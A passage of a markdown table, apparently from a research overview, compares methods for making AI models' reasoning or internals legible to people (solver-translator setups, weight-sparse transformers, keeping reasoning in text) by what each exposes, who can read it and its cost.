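| Separate solver and translator | A checkable version of each solution | A small model (not tested with people) | 56.9% accuracy instead of 57.0%, plus a second model |
| Mutual-information objective | Information in the reasoning about the output | The model itself and AI judges (not tested with people) | Little or no accuracy, but usually longer reasoning |
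| Training on human similarity judgements | Human groupings of pictured objects | People who use those categories | No general loss, with gains in 32 of 40 one-example tests |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits that people can trace | Researchers, at about a day per circuit | Lower ability at a given size and very inefficient training |
| Keeping reasoning in text | Written steps on long tasks | Anyone who can follow the text | Unknown for frontier models |
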